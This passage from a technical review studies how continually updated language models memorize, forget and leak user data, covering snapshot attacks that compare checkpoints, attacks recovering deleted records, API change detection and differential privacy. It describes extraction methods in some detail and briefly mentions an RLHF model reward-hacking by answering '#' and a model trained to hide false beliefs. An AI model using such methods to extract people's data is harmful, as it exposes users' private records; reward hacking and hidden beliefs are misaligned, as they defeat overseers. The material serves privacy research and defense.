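Users opt in or out between training runs. Borkar and colleagues imitated this by building ten datasets. The first contained 10% of the addresses, and each later dataset kept the previous ones and added another 10%. They fine-tuned a new copy of GPT-2 XL on each dataset for three epochs.

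Training on all of the addresses instead of half raised the number extracted from 57 to 283. Adding data also made the addresses already in the dataset easier to extract. Of the first 10% of addresses, up to 7.5 times more could be extracted from the model trained on everything than from the model trained on that 10% alone. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger dataset, the larger one made the existing addresses easier to extract. The reported p-value, below 10^−8, probably overstates the certainty because all 45 comparisons reuse the same ten models, but the pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance.

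Removing some addresses from the training data also exposed others. The researchers extracted what addresses they could, deleted those from the dataset, fine-tuned the original model again without them, and repeated the attack with the same prompts. The attack extracted none of the deleted addresses but found new ones. The prompts extracted nothing more only after four rounds. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether the randomness of retraining explained this, the researchers trained five more models with nothing removed. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

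The newly exposed addresses were already easier for the original model to predict than the addresses that never surfaced, which suggests that they had been close to extractable from the start. Earlier work on image classifiers called this the onion effect because removing one layer of memorized data exposes the next. Removing the data of a person who opts out may therefore protect that person but expose someone who stays in.

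### How models forget

As a model trains on new data, it also forgets old data. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues measured how fast this happens in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022). They put canaries into the training data of a speech recognition model, repeated each one 20 times, and removed them after 50,000 training steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, the canaries' average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 bits, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, it was about 2 bits, close to that of canaries the model had never seen. In a small language model, the canaries' exposure fell to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps.

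Repeated examples stayed memorized longer. In an image classifier, pictures shown ten times were easier to identify as training data after 20,000 more training steps than pictures shown once were after 200. Unusual examples also stayed memorized longer. So did examples that the model learned just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The smaller updates that followed did less to overwrite them.

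Jagielski and colleagues also proved a result for a much simpler learning problem, estimating the average of random data by gradient descent. Suppose two training runs differ only in their first example, which is v in one run and −v in the other, and both then continue for k steps on randomly drawn data. The difference between the two distributions of possible results, measured by a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order α, is at most:

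(2α / k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v

The last factor measures how large v is compared with the spread of the data, Σ. In one dimension it is v²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. Taking ten times as many later steps cuts the bound to a tenth, and an example three times as extreme needs nine times as many steps to reach the same bound. Neural networks do not satisfy the proof's assumptions, but the experiments showed the same pattern.

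This protection depends on the attacker not knowing what the model was trained on afterwards. In another experiment, an attacker who knew the entire training set and its exact order could replay the training and still tell, dozens of passes later, whether an example had been included. The study also assumed that only the final model is released. A vendor that publishes many intermediate checkpoints loses part of that protection.

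The best evidence on larger language models comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of open models built for studying memorization. The researchers trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They added book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions to the data for some training runs, repeating each between 0 and 256 times. They assigned the repeat counts at random, so they could measure the effect of repetition directly.

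Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the same inserted text less than models trained on fewer tokens, because the larger corpus diluted it. When Wei and colleagues inserted the text only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized it. When they inserted it only during the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread it over the whole run. They therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training and following it with a lot of other data.

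The inserted chats had randomly assigned usernames. Given a description of a user's personality and interests, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username from ten options at most 34% of the time, for chats repeated 64 times. It did little better than chance when given the username and asked for the description. Models trained on many paraphrases of a biography, instead of exact copies, could still supply the person's details. A developer who summarizes user sessions before training on them would therefore have to remove personal details from the summaries to keep the model from memorizing them.

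### When forgetting wins

Forgetting and assisted memorization can happen in the same training run, and which one happens to a given record depends largely on what the model trains on next. The model will probably forget a record that occurs once, early in a long run of varied and mostly unrelated text, as in *Hubble*'s early insertions and most of pretraining. Assisted memorization is more likely when the later data is narrow and full of similar records, as in the fine-tuning experiments with email addresses.

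A model that learns from live use is closer to the second situation. Its data comes from the same customers day after day, so a firm's file names and code keep recurring and the model has little chance to forget them. The model always trains on the newest sessions last before release, and *Hubble* found the most memorization in data seen last. Jagielski and colleagues advise training for thousands of steps after an example's last use before releasing the model. A five-hour cycle with very large batches probably contains far fewer steps. Forgetting may still protect a customer who leaves, if no similar customers remain.

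Continued training can revive old data even when the new text does not overlap with it. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's tests, the number of real Enron addresses that Qwen3.5-397B listed on request rose from 5 to 65 after reinforcement learning on unrelated facts. Their figures come from the checkpoint that leaked most in each run, so other checkpoints might have leaked less.

### Imitation, preferences and rewards

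The training method also affects how much user text enters the weights. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the example, so training on a user's code directly teaches the model to write that code. Preference tuning also trains the model directly on the text, using pairs of answers and making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people like. The main model then writes its own answers and receives only the reward model's scores.

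Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They took an AI-generated set of about 6,500 Python programs and replaced some file paths with invented ones that looked personal, such as a path with someone's full name as a folder name. They counted an example as memorized if the model's completion was within 10% of the original, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and a control model that had never seen the example did not come close.

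| Training method | Model | Code examples memorized | Personal-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Preference tuning (IPO) | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Preference tuning (IPO) | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| RLHF, data used for the reward model | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |

Models trained with identity preference optimization (IPO), a preference-tuning method, memorized about as much code as those trained with supervised fine-tuning but almost none of the file paths, so IPO's risk seems to vary with the data. This comparison is imperfect because the IPO runs used different models. The evidence for a gap between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF is much stronger, since both used Gemini Nano-1. Memorization of reward-model data was also very low in checks on a larger model and on ordinary English text.

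RLHF normally includes a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the model it started from. Pappu and colleagues weakened this penalty to test whether it explained the low memorization rates. One model then answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a Python comment, apparently because the reward model had learned to give comments high scores. They tried again with a reward model trained only on the file paths, and still found no memorization. Training a model on reward scores seems to pass on little of the text the reward model was trained on.

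The main model does receive the prompts during reinforcement learning, so it could memorize them. But even after 70 passes over the data with a weak penalty, Gemini Nano-1 had memorized fewer than 0.5% of them.

Reinforcement learning did not fully erase what the model had memorized earlier. Of 319 code examples that a model had memorized in supervised fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorized afterwards. The paper's abstract says most such examples remain, but these figures are slightly under half. The penalty mattered more for the file paths. The model reproduced 54.8% of them before reinforcement learning and the same share afterwards under a strong penalty, but only 12.6% under a weak one.

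A weak penalty may not always be good for privacy. When Zhang and Mireshghallah trained with no penalty, old addresses became easier to extract. Their training rewarded the recall of obscure facts, whereas Pappu and colleagues rewarded good code, which may explain why the results differ.

### Distillation

Distillation, which some proposed systems use to learn from users, seems to store less of the training text than ordinary fine-tuning. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages of web text. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match this teacher's probabilities on the same passages. The student memorized 0.07% of them, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size fine-tuned in the ordinary way and 0.33% for the teacher. The student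 also predicted new text slightly better than the ordinary model.

The student inherited only 18, or about 0.9%, of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary small model had not. Nearly everything the student memorized was text that both of the other models had memorized too. When the researchers trained the student on text that the teacher had written, instead of on the teacher's probabilities, the student inherited 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorized passages.

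These results may not carry over to self-distillation from a user's corrections, because the corrections may contain private details. If a user writes that the client's name is Halvorsen, the student may learn to predict that name too. A correction about style contains no such detail, so the risk depends on what users write.

### How many bits a reward carries

*LoRA Without Regret*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to store little. It argues that supervised learning gives the model some information with every token, while reinforcement learning gives it roughly one number per episode, such as whether the final answer was right. If episodes run to thousands of tokens, the model absorbs about a thousand times less information per token than it would from supervised learning.

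The post gives an example of a run with 10,000 math problems and 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit, right or wrong, the run provides 10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to hold that. In Thinking Machines' experiments, reinforcement learning worked as well with adapters of this size as it did when training all of the model's weights.

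The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of capacity per token of training data. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the intuition that reinforcement learning is inefficient in information terms, and describes as puzzling how well it works nevertheless. It may work partly because it mostly brings out abilities the model already has, which takes less information than teaching new ones.

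Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can change the weights during training, so it can indirectly test how much information a training method needs from each record. A method that needs little should lose little under the limit. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the MATH benchmark by 2.51 points under such a limit, compared with 2.96 points without one. Supervised training on full worked solutions gained nothing under the same kind of limit. On CommonsenseQA, a test with short answers, private supervised training did as well as private reinforcement learning, which fits the argument because a short answer also carries few bits. Some of the MATH gain may come from answer formatting, since it shrinks to 1.26 points when a different program extracts the answers.

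### Agents that quote their users' files

The one-bit argument covers only the information that the reward adds to a transcript, not the information already in it. This omission hardly matters in math training, where the model writes the transcript itself and the question is usually public, but it does matter for an agent like Composer, whose output often repeats the customer's code.

A typical reinforcement learning update has this form:

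change in weights ∝ advantage × Σ gradient of log P(token | earlier text)

The policy-gradient update sums over every token the agent wrote, so its direction depends on those tokens even if the advantage is a single number for the whole session. Suppose the agent copies a nine-digit account number into a new file and the user keeps the edit. A single update makes each digit more likely, because the digits are in the transcript. Learning the number from the reward alone would take at least 30 sessions, since the number contains about 30 bits of information and each reward provides perhaps one.

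The update may be very weak when the agent copies a number from a file it has just read. The gradient of log P with respect to a token's own score, which the model converts into the probability P, is 1 − P. An agent that is copying may give each digit a probability of 0.999, so the gradient is 0.001. Supervised training on the same number without the file in view might start from a probability of 0.1 per digit, where the gradient is 0.9, about 900 times larger. The update also mainly strengthens copying from an open file, whereas a leak requires the model to recall the number when the file is absent.

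This calculation is less reassuring for text the agent writes with some uncertainty, such as a summary of how a customer's system works, or for names that come up in thousands of sessions. It also assumes that the developer trains only on what the agent writes. Including the contents of files the agent read would amount to ordinary supervised training on the customer's code.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning stores more than the one-bit argument implies. *Extracting alignment data in open models* found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on public math questions, reproduced some of those questions word for word. The probability of certain questions had risen from about 10^−11 to 10^−5, even though the training objective does not reward the model for writing questions. The researchers could not say why. The model may often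 repeat the question while working on it, so that the update reinforces the repeated words as part of the output. If so, a coding agent that repeats a customer's code could memorize it in the same way. Some of the increase may instead reflect a general shift towards math questions, since the measurement covered only questions from the training set.

Ordinary membership inference tests may also miss what reinforcement learning leaves behind. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) contrasts this kind of training with fixed-target supervision, where an attacker can check the probability of one known answer. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training questions could change a model's behavior without a matching improvement in membership inference based on probabilities.

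None of these experiments used an agent that works in private files, so it is not yet known how much such an agent retains. A developer could test this by having the agent edit test repositories that contain canaries, training the model on that work, and then measuring the canaries' exposure without the files in context, both after that update and after later ones.

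## What comparing two versions of a model reveals

A model that keeps updating can leak data in a way that a frozen model cannot, because comparing two checkpoints can reveal the data it learned between them. Researchers call this a snapshot attack. In the earlier example, training made a private message 100,000 times more probable. Someone with only the later checkpoint would see one very improbable sentence among countless others, while someone with both would see that its probability had jumped and that those of unrelated sentences had barely changed. The comparison can also reveal data that a developer has deleted, since the deleted sentences are likely to lose the most probability.

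### Who can hold two versions

Anyone who downloads open weights can keep the old file when a new one comes out and compare the two. With a fine-tuned model, they may not even need a second release, because the base model is often public. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an organization that trains a public model on its own email. Any employee who can query the fine-tuned model can also download the original. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests whether a record was in the fine-tuning data by running it once through the base model and once through the fine-tuned one.

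Users of a closed model cannot keep its weights, but they can save its answers, and the token probabilities if the vendor's API returns them, then send the same prompts after an update and compare. Insiders often have better access. *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks on deleted data, points out that companies keep old versions for rollback and auditing, so engineers, platform operators and auditors may have legitimate access to both the old and new models.

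Outsiders can also download Kimi K2.5, the model Composer was built from, but the changes from Cursor's own training before release would probably hide most of what any one customer contributed. Comparing two consecutive Composer checkpoints would reveal much more.

### The differential score

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, were the first to systematically study snapshot attacks on language models. They tested recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older design, and a four-layer transformer, all tiny by current standards. The attacker could see the full output probabilities of both versions of a model but needed no knowledge of the training data.

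The attack gives each phrase a differential score, which adds up how much the update raised the probability of each token:

differential score = Σ [P_new(token | earlier tokens) − P_old(token | earlier tokens)]

If the update raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.81, that token adds 0.8 to the score. No token can add more than 1, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5. A relative version of the score divides each increase by the old probability, which gives more weight to tokens that were improbable before the update.

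A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word phrases, far too many to score. The attack therefore uses beam search, which builds phrases one token at a time and drops the weaker candidates at each step. It starts with all 10,000 single tokens, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the 5,000 best pairs. It then extends those pairs and keeps the 2,500 best triples, and so on.

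The researchers used grammatical five-word phrases as canaries, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices." They recovered a canary that made up only one token in a million of the training text, which meant five insertions in their dataset of 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. Carlini and colleagues had earlier attacked a single model of a similar kind and failed to find the middle word of a canary that occurred twice as often, even when they supplied the other four words.

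Phrases made of rare words were the easiest to recover. At one token in a million, a canary of rare words scored 2.83 in the Reddit RNN, while one that mixed rare and common words scored 0.23. Beam search also tends to miss phrases that begin with common words, because their first tokens score too low to be kept in the early rounds.

The researchers then added real messages from an online discussion group about the Middle East. Given the word "Turkey," the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. That phrase occurred six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search of the updated model alone did not find it among the top 10,000 results. "Israel allows freedom of religion" occurred three times in the messages, and the search ranked it first only when given the first four words.

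Some high-scoring phrases, such as "partition of northern Israel," did not appear in the messages. An attacker without the data could not be sure which phrases were real quotations, but would still learn what people had been discussing.

### How the developer makes the update

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared retraining, where the developer trains a new model from scratch on the old and new data together, with continued training, where the developer trains the existing model further on the new data. They also tried to hide the canary among extra public data. These are the differential scores for the "NASA" canary in the Reddit RNN:

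| Type of update | Canary is 1 token in 1,000,000 | Canary is 1 token in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, no extra public data | 0.23 | 3.04 |
| Retraining, with as much extra public data as original data | 0.23 | 3.04 |
| Continued training, with the same amount of extra data | 0.46 | 3.27 |
| Continued training, then a second stage on other public data | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Continued training leaked more than retraining, and the extra public data did not hide the canary. It had mixed effects on real phrases. When the researchers continued training with as much added public data as the model had originally trained on, the relative score for "little resistance was offered," which occurred 12 times, fell from 215 to 5.6. The score for "Center for Policy Research," which occurred 93 times, fell from 277 to 118, and the phrase remained easy to find. Extra data can therefore help hide a phrase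 that people wrote a few times, but it helps less with one they repeated often.

The second stage of training, on public text after the model had seen the canary, cut the canary's score much more sharply, to between a twelfth and a fortieth of its earlier value. The attacker saw only the final model. A developer could do the same by training on user data first and public data second, then releasing only the last checkpoint. The protection is lost if someone obtains the checkpoint saved between the two stages.

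### Adding noise and truncating outputs

The same study tested differential privacy by capping each training sequence's influence on an update and adding random noise. The score of a canary inserted 50 times fell from 3.94 to 0.00045 with epsilon at 5, and to 0.0021 with a much looser epsilon of 111. The beam search no longer found the canary in either case, but the models had become nearly useless. Their accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 11.9% and 13.3%, respectively, and they mostly predicted common words, so they would be unlikely to reveal the canary anyway. The privacy guarantee also covered only single sequences, so it did not formally apply to a canary that appeared in 50 of them.

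Truncating the output had a much smaller drawback, since the vendor withheld some of the model's predictions but did not make the rest worse. The attacker still had full access to the old model but received only the few most probable next tokens from the new one. As the researchers shortened this list, the attack found phrases that looked less and less specific to the private messages. Truncation worked less well after continued training than after retraining. It also requires the vendor to control access to the new model, so it cannot protect weights that people have already downloaded.

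### Recovering data after its deletion

When a user asks a company to delete their data, the company can retrain its model without it. Researchers call this exact unlearning, because the new model has never seen the deleted data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that exact unlearning can help an attacker who kept the old version, even though users might expect it to be the safest response to their request.

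Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and wants the rest. The attack starts from the new model's prediction for each next token and pushes it in the direction of the old model's:

log score = log P_after + w × (log P_before − log P_after)

P_before and P_after are the token's probabilities before and after the deletion. The guidance scale, w, sets how strongly the attack exaggerates the difference between them. At w = 1 the score is P_before, and at w = 2 it is P_before² / P_after.

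Suppose the next word in a deleted medical record is a rare diagnosis, with a probability of 0.02 in the old model and 0.001 in the new one. At w = 2, the diagnosis scores 0.02² / 0.001 = 0.4. A common word with a probability of 0.3 in both models scores 0.3² / 0.3 = 0.3. The old model alone would have selected the common word, but the comparison selects the diagnosis. At w = 1.4, the diagnosis would score only about 0.07, and the comparison would select the common word.

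The formula can also give meaningless tokens high scores. One whose probability falls from 10^−6 to 10^−12 would score 1, higher than both words. Wu and colleagues therefore considered only tokens that the old model gave at least 1/100,000 of the probability of its top choice. In this example, that excludes any token with a probability below 3 × 10^−6.

They tested the attack on two small open models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned each model on a dataset, then started again from the public base model and fine-tuned it on the same data minus a random 10%. The attacker usually had the first half of each deleted passage. The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest exactly:

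| Dataset | Model | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (news articles) | Phi-1.5 | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE (news articles) | Llama2-7B | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU (invented author biographies) | Phi-1.5 | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU (invented author biographies) | Llama2-7B | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP (biology papers) | Phi-1.5 | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP (biology papers) | Llama2-7B | 5.0% | 7.5% |

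The new version alone reproduced at most 1.3% of the passages, so retraining protected the data from anyone who had only that version. For Llama2-7B on news articles, most of the leak came from the old model alone, and comparing the two versions added only 5.4 percentage points. The comparison also helped less when the old model had trained on the data more times, since that model could already reproduce more of it alone.

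In another test, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 invented patient records and deleted 100 of them. Knowing only details such as a patient's name, birth date and visit date, the attacker reproduced 14% of the deleted records exactly using the old version alone and 21% using both versions. Training went through these records 11 times, which probably made them easier to extract than most user data.

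Adding unrelated training data was again a poor defense, since even ten times the amount of data the researchers had deleted lowered the extraction rate only slightly. Adding enough noise to the updates largely removed the attacker's advantage, but it also removed most of the model's gains from fine-tuning.

### Attacks that need no known beginning

The attacker in *Breaking the Gold Standard* must already know how a deleted passage starts. *TRACE* removes that requirement when developers use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it.

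The attack begins with the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. In many models, unlearning a passage changes the embeddings only of tokens that occur in it. Subtracting one version's embeddings from the other's therefore gives the attacker the vocabulary of the deleted text. The attack then assembles sentences from this vocabulary, looking for ones that the old model finds natural and the new model finds strange. It measures this with perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict:

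score = (perplexity_after − perplexity_before) / perplexity_before^A

The exponent A grows with the length of the text. If A is 3, a deleted sentence whose perplexity rises from 2 to 20 scores 18 / 8 = 2.25. An ordinary sentence that rises from 2 to 2.5 scores about 0.06. Gibberish that rises from 50 to 500 scores 0.0036, because its perplexity was already high under the old model.

When the developer deleted eight passages at a time from Llama2-13B, the largest model tested, the attack exactly reconstructed 92.5% to 96.25% of them. The passages were short news sentences and question–answer pairs, and the model had trained on each one five times. When the developer deleted 128 at a time from Llama2-7B, the success rate was still 71–74%.

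The attack became much weaker under less favorable conditions. In a test on the small TinyLlama model with four rounds of training, it exactly recovered 51.25% of passages with access to the weights, but 27.5% with token probabilities alone. After exact retraining, it recovered only 5%. Further fine-tuning on other text helped protect the deleted passages, partly because it changed the embeddings of more tokens. An update drawn from thousands of users would probably change the embeddings of almost every token in the vocabulary, which would make the attack's first step useless.

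Providers may want to compare versions for a legitimate reason, to prove that they deleted data. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) proposes using the average of log P_before − log P_after over a record's tokens, the same difference that Wu and colleagues exploit. The paper argues that an outsider who can query only the new model cannot calculate this difference. That is true, but someone who kept the old model can. The paper's system for concealing the gap also drafts answers with the original model and rejects drafts that reveal deleted content, so the provider would have to keep using a model that contains the deleted data.

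### What comparisons reveal about larger models

The extraction attacks above used models of at most 13 billion parameters. Research on larger models comes mainly from model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what fine-tuning changed. Researchers usually use it to detect hidden or harmful behavior, but a competitor could use the same tools to learn what a company's customers are working on.

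*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ran ordinary web text through a base model and its fine-tuned version. At each position it listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most, then counted which tokens were listed most often. It tested this method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models like recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. The most frequently listed tokens included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin," and together they matched at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

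Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data can make its subject harder to detect. Kocher and colleagues tested mixtures with up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. At every ratio, their method found more relevant tokens than the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which compares the models' internal activations on the first few tokens of random text.

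These methods recover topics rather than individual records. If one firm's sessions mentioned an unreleased product often enough, the product's name might appear on such a list, but a bank account number almost certainly would not. Other work also looks at general properties of the data. *WARP* (2026) estimates how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from each subject area, and *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) looks for data that would train the model as well as the real data did.

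It is less clear how much of this applies to reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) found that weight changes in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters revealed whether training had taught the models to comply with harmful requests. It covered only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning for future work.

### When an API hides its probabilities

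Most of these attacks need token probabilities, which many vendors do not provide. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects to many companies' models. Only 164 (23%) returned probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Many vendors therefore already truncate their outputs, though not necessarily for privacy.

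Even a short list of token probabilities can show that a model has changed. In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent a model the single letter "x" and compared the probabilities of its first output token. This method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but none of the providers they contacted gave details.

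An update can be detected even when an API hides all token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes outputs one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one appears. The method needs only the output text, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints. Like the probability test, it detects a change but does not identify the data that caused it, and the cause may be new hardware or software instead of new weights.

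Extracting a record from output text alone would take far more work. An attacker could estimate a token's probability by repeated sampling, but if that probability were 0.001, a usable estimate would take several thousand answers from each version. The attacker would need such an estimate for every token of the secret. They would also have to collect the old version's answers before the update, which means knowing in advance which prompts mattered.

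### Large batches and frequent releases

Very large updates like Cursor's make each person's contribution harder to isolate. The smallest canary in the 2020 study made up one token in a million. A five-token secret would have to appear 200 times to make up the same share of a billion-token update. A password pasted once would fall far short, but the name of an internal project might appear often enough. This is only a rough guide, since today's much larger models may memorize text from fewer repetitions, and a reward-based update may retain less of it.

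The time between observations matters too. Someone who saved Composer's outputs once a week would be comparing versions more than 30 five-hour cycles apart, and the later cycles would partly obscure the traces of earlier ones, as the second stage of training did for the canary. Someone who saved outputs after every release would lose much less information. Cursor could make these comparisons harder by releasing only some of its checkpoints, but it would then collect less on-policy training data.

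## Limiting each user's effect on the weights with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the weights can depend on any one person's data. It therefore protects even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, while truncating a model's outputs or mixing in public data defends only against particular attacks. Differential privacy also protects against snapshot attacks if the guarantee applies to every version the developer releases.

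A randomized training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes O:

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Suppose the outcome is that the trained model completes a particular sentence with Anna's address, and a model trained without her record has a 1% chance of doing that. At an epsilon of 1, a model trained with her record has at most a 2.7% chance, plus δ. The same limit applies with the two datasets swapped.

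Delta (δ) allows for a small probability that the limit fails. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers usually set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. At δ = 1/n, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen person's entire file and still satisfy the definition.

### What a given epsilon allows

Suppose a developer flips a coin to decide whether to include Anna's record, and an attacker who knows all the other records inspects the weights and guesses the result. A bound that Liu and colleagues use in *Beyond Indistinguishability* implies that the attacker is right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time, ignoring δ:

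| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

According to Xu, in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, people in the field consider an epsilon of 1 strong and 10 reasonable. The table shows that an epsilon of 10 allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether Anna took part. Real attackers usually learn much less than the limit allows, because they rarely know every other record, and even a large epsilon can protect some secrets well.

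### DP-SGD

Most private training uses DP-SGD, a modified version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would improve the model's prediction on an example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples. Each DP-SGD update takes four steps:

1. The training system includes each record in the batch at random, with a fixed probability.
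2. It computes each record's gradient separately and clips it. If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, the system scales it down to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and uses it to update the weights.

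With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the system shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. Removing one record can therefore change the total by at most 1, and the noise hides a change of that size. Random sampling also helps because an attacker cannot know which updates included the record.

An accountant, a program that tracks privacy loss, then calculates epsilon from the sampling probability, the noise multiplier and the number of updates. C doesn't affect epsilon, because the noise grows in proportion to C. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, 50 updates on about 7,000 math problems required a noise multiplier of 0.484 for an epsilon of 8, and 100 updates on a similar number required 0.520. That epsilon doesn't include the privacy loss from the pilot runs used to choose the settings, a common omission in private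 fine-tuning.

### One record or one user

Differential privacy protects whatever the developer counts as a record. If a record is one message, a person who sends many messages gets a weaker guarantee. Under a rule called group privacy, ε for one record becomes kε for k records, and δ grows even faster.

In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted the emails per sender in their version of the Enron corpus. The median was 2, the mean 13.2 and the maximum 5,049. With an epsilon of 1 per email, the median sender would have an epsilon of 2 and the heaviest sender 5,049, which is no protection. A per-example guarantee would also leave heavy users of a coding agent unprotected.

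User-level differential privacy limits how much the result of training can differ with and without everything a person contributed. Chua and colleagues tested two ways to achieve it. One keeps at most k emails per person and adds enough noise to hide the effect of all k. The other samples people instead of emails, averages the gradients of several emails from each person, and clips the average. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) and measured its perplexity on other emails. Sampling people gave slightly lower perplexity, at 28.3 with an epsilon of 8 and 33.4 with an epsilon of 1. Without noise, perplexity was about 18.6.

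The loss was smaller on book summaries, where the protected unit was a book. Perplexity rose from about 24.1 without noise to 27.0 at an epsilon of 8. Chua and colleagues also examined an algorithm with the best theoretical guarantees known. It adds less noise when different users' gradients are close together, but the gradients in both datasets were about ten times too far apart for this to help.

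*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two approaches on a 350-million-parameter model, using datasets with hundreds of thousands of users. It also improved the privacy accounting for the approach that samples individual examples, so that epsilon grew almost linearly with the number of examples per user instead of exponentially. The experiments shuffled the data, but the proofs require random sampling, so a company with real private data could not copy the setup and quote the same epsilon.

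Sampling users generally worked better when each person's examples were varied. According to the paper's abstract, sampling users is significantly better under strong privacy, but Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, describe strong privacy as an exception to this pattern, at least on one news dataset. With either method, the fine-tuned models outperformed the original pretrained model, so the noise did not cancel out the benefit of the users' data.

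Ganesh and Charles also explain how to choose the maximum number of examples per user. A high maximum requires more noise to protect the heaviest users, while a low one discards data. With example-level sampling, they found that the median number of examples per user worked well as the maximum. On the Enron data, that would mean training on at most two of the heaviest sender's 5,049 emails.

### How privacy loss adds up over repeated updates

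A model that keeps learning uses more of its privacy budget each time it trains on the same person's data, whereas a one-off training run uses its budget only once. This accumulation is called composition.

A model updated every five hours gets 8,760 / 5 = 1,752 updates a year. Basic composition adds the epsilons of these updates. If each has a user-level epsilon of 0.1, the yearly total for someone who contributes to all of them is 1,752 × 0.1, or about 175.

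Advanced composition gives a smaller total by allowing a little more delta. For k updates with an epsilon of ε each, and an added delta of δ′, the total is:

ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + kε × (e^ε − 1)

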